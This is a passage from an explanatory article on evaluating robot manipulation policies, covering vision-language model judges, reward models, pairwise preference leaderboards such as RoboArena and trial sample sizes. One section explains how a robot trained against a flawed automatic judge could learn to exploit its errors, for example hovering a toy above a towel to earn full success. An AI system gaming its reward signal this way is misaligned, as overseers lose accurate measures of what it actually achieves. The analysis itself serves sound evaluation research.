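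### Vision-language models as general judges

AutoEval's drawer classifier can't score a task that involves a mug. Many researchers therefore give a general vision-language model the instruction and some frames from a recording, and ask it whether the robot succeeded. This is cheap and needs no new training for each task. The open judge described in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) takes about a quarter of a second per trial and costs about 19 cents in computing per thousand trials.

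RoboJev receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other cameras. It calculates a probability of success from its scores for the words "true" and "false". Chen compared it with general models that received only four frames. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

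| Judge | Main-camera frames | Familiar type of robot (268 trials) | Laboratories and robots not used in training (459 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model RoboJev started from | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Chen's extra training helped with the familiar robot and made no clear difference elsewhere. The general models' accuracy fell between the two sets by about as much as the trained model's, although Chen had not trained them on either set, so the second set is probably harder in itself. A judge's accuracy on one collection of videos is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

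Chen also used 200 clips from public robot datasets. A human labeller could tell whether the robot had succeeded in only 135 of them, and RoboJev and the three general models in the table agreed with the labeller on 93% to 94% of those. A judge that has to choose between success and failure will still give an answer for clips like the other 65, so in practice its results would include many verdicts that nobody could confirm from the video. Letting the judge answer "unclear" and sending those trials to a person would be safer.

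Results were less favourable in a broader test, though it used somewhat older models. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) ran 13 judges on 2,197 trials from 14 sources. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best average balanced accuracy, at 77%.

Five of the judges were specialist models that other researchers had trained to detect robot failures, and all five did worse than the general models they started from. One of them, RoboFAC, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the trials in its original test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well. In a balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

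### Contacts, near misses and plausible endings

Judges do best when they can tell the outcome from which object moved and where it went, and much worse when the outcome depends on contact. None of the 13 judges in *FailBench* scored above 60% on recordings of people using a robot arm to assemble parts on a test board. A peg that stops just short of its hole may differ from a fully inserted one by a few dozen pixels, and the fingers or the part itself may hide the gap.

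Part of the problem is that the region that decides the outcome is small. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first mark that region, then judge the same video cropped to it. Average balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and on the assembly recordings it raised the score only from 56.7% to 59.1%. Force sensors or sound might help more. Four of the sources included force or sound recordings, but the judges received only images and text.

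Longer recordings of the whole scene can also mislead a judge when the robot's movements look right. In one case, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but Google's Gemma 4 model described the apple as clearly visible inside it and answered "success". In another, the robot had to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. The grapes seemed to be between the fingers from one camera, and the model answered "success" although two other views showed them on the table. Navasardyan and colleagues found these cases by informal inspection, so the examples don't show how common each error is. The model's written reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers than for right ones, which suggests that more reasoning alone wouldn't fix the errors.

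These examples suggest that judges tend to assume success when the evidence is unclear, but that isn't true of all of them. *OSCAR* (2026) tested a judge on 100 real clips, half of them successes. It agreed with the human labels on 78. It correctly rejected 90% of the failures but recognised only 66% of the successes. If a policy's true success rate is p, this judge would report on average

0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56p.

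A policy that succeeds 80% of the time would score about 55%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time about 21%. The better policy still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 34. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula to estimate the true success rates, but only if those error rates are the same for both policies. If one policy tends to miss the target widely and the other tends to stop just short of it, the judge will probably count more of the second policy's failures as successes.

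Agreement between model judges is a poor substitute for human labels. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) scored robot videos with three models and kept the two whose answers agreed most by Cohen's kappa, although it also checked its main result with other measures. In *FailBench*, the two judges with the most similar errors both called almost every trial a failure. Kappa can reveal that kind of agreement, but not a mistake that both models make, such as judging that a hovering toy is on a towel.

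### Training a robot against its judge

An automatic judge can also supply the reward in *reinforcement learning*, in which a robot attempts a task many times and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents judges built for this purpose. These judges score the end of a trial from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement of the task, with a 4 if the robot missed one minor requirement.

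Because most public recordings show successes, Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing videos with different instructions or cutting them short. On the test set of 2,831 examples, the larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.665 of a point on the five-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691.

A person checked every test example, but saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting it before approving or rejecting the example. GPT-5 mini had already filtered the artificial failures. Both steps may have favoured examples that GPT-5 mini judges well. RoboReward also did not keep its lead on *FailBench*, where its balanced accuracy was 62%, against 77% for Gemini 3 Flash.

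The more practical test is whether a robot learns from the rewards. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on a physical arm using the same learning method with three different sources of reward. Each number below is the success rate in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
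| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the difference between 75% and 50% could be chance. But a 10% success rate is almost certainly worse than 75%, so a poor judge can waste most of the benefit of training. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that policies ended up better when the judge was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.83.

Their examples of errors by Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model trained for robotics, help explain the low scores. It gave 5 out of 5 to a trial in which the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot opened it. It also gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. A robot trained on such scores would get no extra reward for letting go. The results don't show whether the robot learned to exploit these errors or received rewards too unreliable to learn from.

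Exploitation is the more serious risk for measurement, because training changes which trials the judge scores. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to count a toy held above the towel as a success, and an untrained robot ends 2 trials in 100 that way. The judge is 98% accurate on those trials. If training then teaches the robot to hold the toy above the towel every time, the judge will report a success rate of 100% when the true rate is zero. Chen gives a similar warning about RoboJev. Nobody has yet measured the effect of using RoboJev as a reward.

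A judge's accuracy before the policy is trained is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards. People should score a fresh sample of trials from the trained policy without seeing the judge's verdicts. Using a second model for the final test instead would help less, since it might also pass a trial in which the monkey never touches the towel.

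## Ranking robots by pairwise preference

It is often easier to decide which of two trials was better than to decide whether a single trial was good enough. In a *pairwise comparison*, an evaluator runs two policies on the same task, without knowing which policies they are, and records a *preference* for one of them. Preference is a different measure from success. If one robot leaves the mug lying on its side on the shelf and the other never finds the mug, both fail, but most people would prefer the first. If both place the mug correctly, the evaluator may still prefer the quicker one.

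Preferences need much less standardisation than success rates. Two laboratories that want to compare success rates need the same criterion, similar mugs and similar starting positions. For a preference, an evaluator only has to judge two trials by the same standard, which can differ from other evaluators' standards. The scene only has to stay the same for the few minutes the two trials take. The shirt-folding policy described earlier failed every trial after a laboratory reorganisation. Another policy tested only before the reorganisation would have had an unfair advantage, but running the two back to back would have tested both in the same conditions.

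### One comparison in RoboArena

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe a network that collects such comparisons at seven universities. Every site has the same kind of robot, an arm with a two-finger gripper on a movable table, but evaluators can choose any scene and task. A comparison goes like this:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and returns only network addresses, which don't reveal the policies' names.
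2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as "put the tape in the drawer".
3. Policy A runs until it completes the task or reaches the time limit.
4. The evaluator puts everything back as closely as possible and runs policy B with the same instruction.
5. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, records which one they preferred and writes down why. They decide for themselves what makes one policy better.
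6. The server stores the feedback with recordings of both trials and adds the result to the ranking.

Because the pairing is random, no policy always goes second, so an imperfect reset should hurt all policies about equally. Evaluators also choose tasks freely, so the ranking partly depends on what they find interesting. If many of them like to test robots on towels, a policy that is good with towels will rank higher.

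### From preferences to ratings

The usual way to turn preferences into a ranking is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each policy an ability θ, and the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their abilities:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

Suppose evaluators preferred A to B in 20 of 30 comparisons and B to C in 15 of 20, and nobody compared A with C. The odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C. The model multiplies these to predict odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 86%. If C's ability is 0, B's is 1.10 and A's is 1.79. With more policies and less consistent results, a computer searches for the abilities that make all the observed preferences most likely.

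Leaderboards usually convert these abilities to the *Elo scale*, which comes from chess. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a lead of 120 points and odds of 6 to 1 to a lead of 311. The original Elo method updates two ratings after each game. If A has a 67% chance of beating B, it gains a third of a fixed number of points for a win and drops two-thirds of that number for a loss. The final ratings depend on the order of the games. This is reasonable for chess players, who improve and decline, but a trained policy normally stays the same, so fitting all the results at once makes more sense.

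The prediction for A against C also assumes that ability is a single quantity. If C is unusually good with tools and A is poor with them, C may beat A on most tool tasks despite its lower rating. Even the strongest policy in the RoboArena study did worse than other policies on some kinds of task.

### How hard tasks distort the ratings

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. Suppose that on moderately hard tasks, policy A succeeds two times in three and policy B one time in three. Only A succeeds in 44% of comparisons, only B succeeds in 11%, and they get the same result in 44%. On very hard tasks, suppose A succeeds 4% of the time and B 1%. They then get the same result in 95% of comparisons, nearly always because both fail.

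On both moderate and very hard tasks, when only one policy succeeds, it is A about four times in five. But evaluators also have to compare trials where both policies succeed or both fail. If they choose at random then, they will prefer A in 67% of the moderate comparisons and about 51% of the very hard ones. The model doesn't account for difficulty, so it treats this change as noise, and A's lead shrinks when evaluators pick harder tasks. In practice the choice isn't random, because one failed attempt often gets further than the other, but the comparisons still provide weaker evidence on very hard tasks.

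Atreya and colleagues therefore extend the model. In their version, the probability that A beats B is the chance that A solves the task and B doesn't, averaged over several types of task:

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θA + ψA,ₜ − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θB + ψB,ₜ − τₜ)]

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), νₜ is the share of comparisons that belong to type t, and τₜ is that type's difficulty. The offset ψA,ₜ allows A to be unusually good or bad at type t. Nobody labels the types, so the software alternates between estimating which type each comparison probably belongs to and adjusting the other parameters to fit.

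With seven policies and the default of 60 types, the software has to estimate about 550 numbers from only 612 preference comparisons. A built-in penalty keeps the abilities and offsets small, which reduces the risk that the model fits noise.

Asking people about difficulty is more direct. In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), paid operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, using four kinds of robot. They recorded a preference, whether each policy succeeded, and how hard the task seemed on a scale from 1 to 10. The main ranking uses the success results and difficulty ratings, and models a policy's chance of success as σ(θ − β), where θ is the policy's ability and β is the task's difficulty. Two failures are evidence that a task is hard and two successes that it is easy, but a record of preferences might show a tie in both cases.

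Each comparison used a different task, so each task has only two results, and the estimate of its difficulty depends heavily on the operator's rating. The ranking still depends on success criteria, although each criterion has to apply to only one pair of trials.

### Seven policies at seven universities

In the 2025 RoboArena experiment, evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. After each comparison, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The reference ranking orders the policies by their average progress score across these trials. Atreya and colleagues then compared several rankings with the reference, including one from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy.

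The last column below measures ranking errors. A policy's error is the largest gap in average progress between it and any policy that the method wrongly ranks above or below it. The column gives the mean of these errors over all seven policies.

| Ranking method | Correlation with the reference | Average size of the worst ordering error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional evaluation | 0.69 | 13 points |
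| Preferences, Elo updates | 0.90 | 5.7 points |
| Preferences, Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7 points |
| Preferences, with task types | 0.98 | 1.8 points |
| Average progress in the compared trials | 0.98 | 1.1 points |

The design favours the pairwise methods because the reference comes from the same scenes and evaluators as the pairwise comparisons, and 1,224 of its 4,284 trials are the ones that were compared. The conventional evaluation was used to predict results in scenes it had never sampled. A fairer test would compute the pairwise ranking from trials at four universities and check it against a reference from the other three.

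The correlations are also less impressive because one policy was so weak. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed RoboArena data on the same seven policies. Six of them had average progress between 35% and 46%, and the seventh, PG-Bin, had 5%. A method that put PG-Bin last and rated the other six equal would have a correlation of 0.97 with these averages, as high as Bradley-Terry's. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a method can put the six better policies in order.

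But the same averages make the conventional evaluation look worse. The best six policies differ by at most 11 points, so an average error of 13 points is possible only if the conventional evaluation did not rank all six above PG-Bin. That would be a serious mistake, and with 44 trials per policy it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The fixed tasks and scenes were probably unrepresentative, which supports Atreya and colleagues' argument for varying them.

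They also found that 100 comparisons were enough for a high-quality ranking. That many may show that PG-Bin is weak, but after 5,106 trials, Badithela and colleagues still couldn't separate the best five policies with 90% confidence.

### Information or taste

In 11% of RoboArena's comparisons, the preference didn't match the progress scores. Either the scores were equal and the evaluator still preferred one policy, or the preferred policy had the lower score. The evaluators' written reasons help to explain some of the cases with equal scores:

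- Both robots moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it too early and had to pick it up again.
- Both robots succeeded, but one moved sluggishly, while the other hesitated at first and then moved quickly.
- Both robots nearly closed a drawer, but one was distracted by some plastic food on the way.
- Both robots put a cup on the table, but one then kept grabbing it.
- Both robots took an object out of a bowl, but one put it on the table next to the bowl, which the evaluator called "the more natural thing to do".

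Most of this is information that a progress score leaves out. An evaluator could have counted the grasps or timed the movement. Even a preference for confident movement may be informative. In another comparison, the evaluator preferred the more decisive policy because its rival had solved the task "by chance after multiple attempts". The evaluator was in effect predicting that the rival would do worse next time. Researchers could test such predictions by checking whether policies preferred at equal progress also succeed more often in other trials.

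The "more natural" placement is closer to a matter of taste, although someone who shares a kitchen with the robot might care about it. To settle such cases, several people could judge the same pair of recordings. If nearly all of them prefer the same trial, the preference reflects something people generally value, but if they split evenly, it is mostly taste. RoboArena's protocol collects only one judgement per comparison, so it can't distinguish taste from generally shared preferences.

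Preferences also omit the size of the difference, which progress scores include. Suppose A beats B by 5 points in 60 comparisons and loses by 50 points in the other 40. A wins more often, but its average progress is 17 points lower. Badithela and colleagues call some Bradley-Terry rankings incorrect by comparing them with average progress, but a ranking can differ from average progress and still accurately reflect what the evaluators preferred.

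In Atreya and colleagues' analysis, a policy called PG-Diff ranked fifth by average progress but second under the Bradley-Terry method that RoboArena's leaderboard uses. Evaluators may have liked the way it moved, or the difference may be chance. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings, which at least makes such differences visible.

### Preferences from videos of simulated trials

Running two physical trials for every judgement is slow. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses software to turn videos of real robots into simulated scenes, runs policies in them and shows pairs of recordings to online workers. The workers, who don't know which policies they are watching, choose the better trial or a tie and must explain their choice in writing. The simulator can restore the starting scene exactly, which removes small differences in setup between the two policies'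 trials.

Jangir and colleagues found that workers' labels were more accurate when they had to give a written reason. They see the explanations mainly as a way to keep people attentive. Accuracy requires a right answer, so this finding must concern the clearer cases, such as comparing a robot that puts a carrot on a plate with one that never touches it. It doesn't show which of two successful trials a careful person should prefer.

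The published ranking of six policies is based on 8,749 comparisons and leaves out ties. Leaving them out can make a small difference between policies look large. If A beats B 10 times, loses 5 times and ties 85 times, the fitted odds of A beating B are 2 to 1, the same as if A had won two-thirds of 100 comparisons with no ties. RoboArena's leaderboard uses a version of Bradley-Terry with an extra parameter for how often ties occur.

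The workers' ranking exactly matched one based on progress scores from a vision-language model, which also received the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator. That supports using the model to rank these six policies, but both rankings came from simulated trials. The check against physical robots tested three policies on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. Jangir and colleagues argue that ordinary people are suitable judges because robots will eventually serve them. That is a good reason to ask them which movements they like, but a person watching a simulated video can't tell whether the real carrot would have slipped.

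### High ranks with low success rates

A preference ranking can't show whether its best policy is any good. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the RoboColosseum tasks into six kinds, such as stacking objects or handling soft materials, and compared the policies by progress. MolmoAct2 ranked above the other four specialised robot policies in all six. Its expected score against an average system was 58% to 77%, where 50% is average, but its success rate was only 6% to 13%. No system, including the general language models, succeeded more than 13% of the time on any kind of task.

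Policies succeeded in 30.7% of trials on tasks that operators rated from 1 to 4 for difficulty, and in 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. Preferences are useful for research on hard tasks because an evaluator can still learn which of two policies is better when both fail.

The same problem affects ratings based on benchmark scores instead of human preferences. In Playground's index, the odds are about 100 to 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra would outscore π0, the best policy of October 2024, on the same benchmark. Yet the best language model completes only about a tenth of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC.

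Choosing the pairs carefully can reduce the number of trials. Nguyen and colleagues prioritized pairs whose relative strength was still uncertain or that had few comparisons. By their estimate, this method needed 400 to 500 comparisons to reach about 90% agreement with the ranking from all the data, while random pairing needed about 1,000. The estimate doesn't test whether the ranking from all the data is correct.

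### A 43-point lead in June 2026

In June 2026 Spirit AI, a Chinese start-up, announced that its model Spirit v1.6 had taken first place on the RoboArena leaderboard with 1,924 points. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had 1,881 and another Nvidia project, DreamZero, had 1,763, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Nvidia's model had held first place for two days. Feng (2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*) reported that Spirit AI said no Chinese model had led the ranking before.

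The 43-point gap was small. If the leaderboard uses the usual Elo scale, evaluators would prefer Spirit v1.6 in about 56 of 100 comparisons with a clear winner. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time in 100 such comparisons. The Next Web also says the benchmark covers navigation, but RoboArena tests a single arm at a table, and most tasks involve picking things up and putting them somewhere.

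RoboArena depends on volunteers and is designed so that a laboratory earns one credit for each comparison it runs, and can spend that credit on a comparison for its own policy. A June 2026 blog post, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, reports that some teams had often left assigned comparisons unfinished. The organisers then marked the entries with few samples. Spirit's entry was competing for first place at the time, but confidence in its ranking was low.

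Abandoning comparisons at random does little harm beyond leaving the ranking with less data, but abandoning them based on which policy is winning does much more. Suppose two policies are equally good, and an evaluator abandons half of the comparisons that one of them is losing. Out of 100 comparisons, that policy will have 50 recorded wins and 25 losses, giving it a lead of 120 points, nearly three times the gap between Spirit and Nvidia. The blog post gives no evidence that any team did this.

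Hiding the policies' names gives only partial protection. Teams host their own policies, so a team assigned its own policy to evaluate could recognise it from the requests to its server. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how well the system withstands evaluators who try to manipulate it. The organisers could count every assigned comparison from the moment the first trial starts, and publish how many each team abandoned.

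Low-sample markers are useful because a Bradley-Terry ranking puts every policy in order, even with little data. Badithela and colleagues ranked 15 RoboArena policies, including some later removed from the leaderboard for having too few evaluations. The leaderboard's method had placed some policies with few trials near the top. Its order also changed among the seven original policies, with PG-FSQ second after 2,450 trials but behind PG-Diff after 5,106. On the larger dataset, the method Badithela and colleagues propose gives a five-way tie for first place, with π0 sixth and PG-Bin last.

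## Repeated trials and statistical confidence

RoboArena's five best policies were still statistically tied after thousands of trials, yet companies often announce a new robot skill with a single video. One success shows that the robot can do the task but gives almost no information about how often it will succeed.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range of true success rates that fit the observed results, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in at least 95% of experiments. A robot with a true success rate p succeeds in all n trials with probability pⁿ. When every trial succeeds, the lower end of the interval is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%. (The other 2.5% is reserved for the upper end.) The lower end is 2.5% for one success in one trial and 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, because 0.832²⁰ is about 0.025. A perfect score over 20 trials is therefore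 compatible with a robot that fails one time in six.

### Medals for a single success

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which challenged robot makers to get their robots to do household tasks such as turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. To win a medal, a team had to be the first to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a robot doing the task by itself in no more than ten times Holson's own time. The rules didn't require a second success or limit the number of failed attempts before the first.

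Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 challenges, according to his 2026 interview with Scientific American, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% and describes the policies as "often not consistent".

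The rules suited Holson's purpose of finding out what robots could do at all. But a viewer can't tell from a winning video whether the robot succeeds half the time or almost never. If a robot succeeds 5% of the time, a team that films 45 attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one success to publish. This is why Physical Intelligence's average is more useful than any of its videos.

Requiring repeated successes would have made the contest much harder, even for people. The second round, which Holson announced in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, also asks for one uncut video and no longer requires normal speed. One of its tasks is to fry an egg and slide it onto a plate without breaking it. Holson says he can do the sliding part two times in three, so he would have about a 2% chance of doing it ten times in a row.

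The value of repeated trials depends on what changes between them as well as on how many there are. More attempts at the same table would not show whether Physical Intelligence's robot can work in other conditions. Holson told Scientific American that it might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Here is the 95% confidence interval for a robot that succeeds in exactly half of its trials:

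| Trials | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 20 | 10 | 27% to 73% |
| 50 | 25 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |

Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. By convention, researchers want a test that announces a difference at most 5% of the time when there isn't one, and that detects a real difference of a chosen size 80% of the time. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂ and their average is p̄, each policy needs about

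n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. For 60% and 70%, this is (1.322 + 0.565)² / 0.01, or about 356 trials per policy. The squared difference at the bottom means that halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials.

| True success rates | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

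Physical robot studies rarely run close to the number of trials in the lower rows. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 60 trials as the usual range. In Abuelsamen's survey of robot hands, 39 papers report the number of physical trials per task or condition. The most common number is 10 and the median is 15.

If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, a statistical test based on 20 trials of each would detect the difference only about one time in ten. The worse policy would get the higher score about one time in five. A laboratory that keeps whichever policy scores higher would sometimes discard real improvements and build on changes that made things worse.

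Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how to express this kind of doubt with *Bayesian* analysis, which starts with a belief about the success rate and updates it with the results. If all success rates from 0 to 100% seem equally likely at first, then after s successes and f failures the updated belief is a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, a curve that gets narrower as trials accumulate. In the pancake test, policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%), but the two curves overlap enough to leave an 11% probability that B is better. With ten times as many trials and about the same percentages, there would be almost no doubt that A is better. Readers can't tell these two situations apart if a paper reports only percentages.

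A paired design can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. Both policies attempt the task from each starting arrangement, and the analysis uses only the arrangements where one succeeds and the other fails. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. This assumes that the policies get different results on 30% of arrangements, a figure that papers don't normally report. If they got different results on 50%, the comparison would need about 96 pairs, which is no better than testing the two policies separately.

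### Trials that aren't independent

These calculations assume that trials are *independent*, meaning that once you know the success rate, the result of one trial doesn't help you predict the result of another. Physical trials often aren't independent because they share a scene, an object, a set of worn gripper pads or an operator who sets them up.

In the energy-bar test from earlier, for example, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran each policy twice from each of ten starting arrangements. The second policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, failing both times from three arrangements and succeeding both times from the other seven. If the 20 trials had been independent, the chance of both attempts matching from every arrangement would have been well under 1%. The second attempt from each arrangement added almost no information, so the test was closer to one with ten trials than one with 20. The interval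 for 14 successes in 20 trials is 46% to 88%, while the interval for 7 in 10 is 35% to 93%.

The starting arrangement can affect the success rate more than the choice of policy does. Two shirt-folding policies in the same study each had five trials from each of five arrangements, and succeeded in 72% and 80% of their trials. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. The 72% policy succeeded in only three of its ten trials from the two harder arrangements, so it would have scored 30% if tested only from those two and 100% if tested only from the easier ones.

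This also helps to explain the shirt-folding failures after the laboratory reorganisation, when the 72% policy went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in eight from the same four arrangements. The earlier calculation, which gave odds of about two in ten thousand, assumed that the old success rate was exactly 65%. An exact test that allows for uncertainty in that rate gives odds of about two in a thousand, which is still strong evidence of a change. Most of that evidence comes from two arrangements where the policy had succeeded in all ten trials before the reorganisation and failed in all four after it. Failures from the two hard arrangements would have been unsurprising even without a change.

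The researchers could detect the change only because they had recorded the starting arrangements and reused them. With new random arrangements, they might have attributed the change to bad luck.

Gradual changes can bias a comparison between policies without anyone noticing. Daylight fades during an afternoon, gripper pads wear smooth, and a shirt gets softer each time the robot folds it. Interleaving the policies' trials in random order spreads these changes across them. But a result from a week with new gripper pads may still be a poor predictor of how the same robot performs six months later.

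Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the same person or group run all the trials, because this makes scoring and set-up more consistent. This is the right approach for comparing two policies, but the success rate also depends on that evaluator's habits. Someone else might place a shirt differently and get a different rate. To measure a rate that also holds elsewhere, a laboratory needs several people to set up the trials, with each of them testing every policy.

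### New objects count more than extra trials

A hundred trials with one mug can give a precise success rate for that mug but very little evidence about other mugs. If a company claims that its robot can handle objects it has never seen, the sample size that matters most is the number of objects tested.

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time with half of all mugs and 30% of the time with the other half, for an average of 60%. A researcher who tests m randomly chosen mugs k times each will get an estimate with a variance of

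B / m + W / (mk).

B is the variance of success rates between mugs, here 0.09, and W is the average variance between trials with the same mug, here 0.15. Extra trials reduce only the second term. The approximate 95% margins below are for three ways of allocating 100 trials.

| Mugs | Trials per mug | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | ±27 points |
| 20 | 5 | ±15 points |
| 100 | 1 | ±10 points |

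With only five mugs, even unlimited trials would leave a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, because the sample might contain four easy mugs and one hard one.

Abuelsamen found that 40 of 113 papers on robot hands state how many unseen objects they tested, and half of those used ten or fewer. The survey proposes 20 objects with five trials each for a rough check, and 93 objects for a claim accurate to within ten percentage points. The larger number would be unreasonable for dishwashers but not for mugs, which are cheap compared with a robot. The objects also have to be a fair sample, since 93 white mugs from one shop wouldn't support a claim about mugs in general.

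### Toyota's 1,800 physical trials

The Toyota Research Institute's 2025 study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, dealt with many of these problems. It tested whether training a policy on many tasks first makes it better at a particular task later. The team trained a general policy on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, then trained copies of it further on individual tasks (*fine-tuning*) and compared them with policies trained from scratch on one task each.

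The comparison used 1,800 physical trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. "Normal" conditions resembled the training data, while the team deliberately made "changed" conditions different from it. The tasks ranged from putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table to coring an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. The team also ran simulated trials, usually 200 per combination.

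The trials were blind, with the policies in random order within each starting arrangement. To restore the scene, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched an image of the intended arrangement laid over it. The team tried to make the tasks hard enough for success rates of about 50%, because policies that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail are difficult to tell apart. Many rates still ended up well above or below that.

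The team showed the uncertainty in each success rate with the same Bayesian method as in the pancake example, but used separate tests to decide whether two policies differed. Checking whether two intervals overlap is too cautious a test. For example, 29 successes in 50 trials gives an interval of 43% to 72%, and 40 in 50 gives 66% to 90%. These intervals overlap, but the difference is significant at the usual 5% level when the two rates are compared directly.

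Testing several pairs of policies creates more chances for a false alarm. Three policies make three pairs, and if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is up to 15%. The team used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed 5% by the number of tests, so each of the three tests has a limit of about 1.7%. It applied this correction within each task but not across tasks, because doing so would have made the limits too strict.

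The table shows how often the fine-tuned policy was better than the single-task policy by these tests.

| Test | Tasks where the fine-tuned policy was clearly better |
|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, physical robot, normal conditions | 2 of 3 |
| Familiar tasks, physical robot, changed conditions | 2 of 5 |
| Familiar tasks, simulation, normal conditions | 3 of 16 |
| Familiar tasks, simulation, changed conditions | 10 of 16 |
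| New complex tasks, physical robot, success rate | 2 of 5 |
| New complex tasks, physical robot, progress score | 4 of 5 |

When the team combined the results across tasks, the fine-tuned policies did better in all of these settings. Their advantage in simulation was also larger under changed conditions. In setting a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on only 15% of the demonstrations made more progress than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

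The study was much less able to detect differences between policies on individual tasks. With 50 trials per policy, an ordinary test needs a difference of about 27 points, such as 50% against 77%, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Correcting for several comparisons makes the required difference larger. In three physical tests of familiar tasks under changed conditions, the team found no clear difference, but one policy could still be 15 points better than the other.

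In eight physical tests on familiar tasks, the general policy without fine-tuning was clearly worse than the single-task policies in three and not clearly different in five. The team later found that it had scaled the training data incorrectly, which may have made this policy worse.

In simulation, the fine-tuned policy was clearly worse on one of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on a different one under changed conditions. Each test had a false-positive rate of at most about 1.7%, so 32 comparisons should produce at most about half a false positive on average, and chance is unlikely to explain both results. The first result was probably real, since the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts to turn a cup upside down. The second, on stacking plates, had no such obvious cause and could more easily be due to chance.

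A larger limitation is that the intervals apply only to the policies the team trained. Training is partly random, so a second run with the same data might have produced a better or worse policy. The fine-tuned policies all came from the same general policy, so even consistent results across tasks can't show how much the results would have changed if the general policy had been retrained. Repeating the general training several times would show this, but it would cost much more.

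Abuelsamen quotes the team's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials. The team's results support this, since even 50 careful trials per policy were often too few to tell two policies apart on one task.

### Stopping early without cheating

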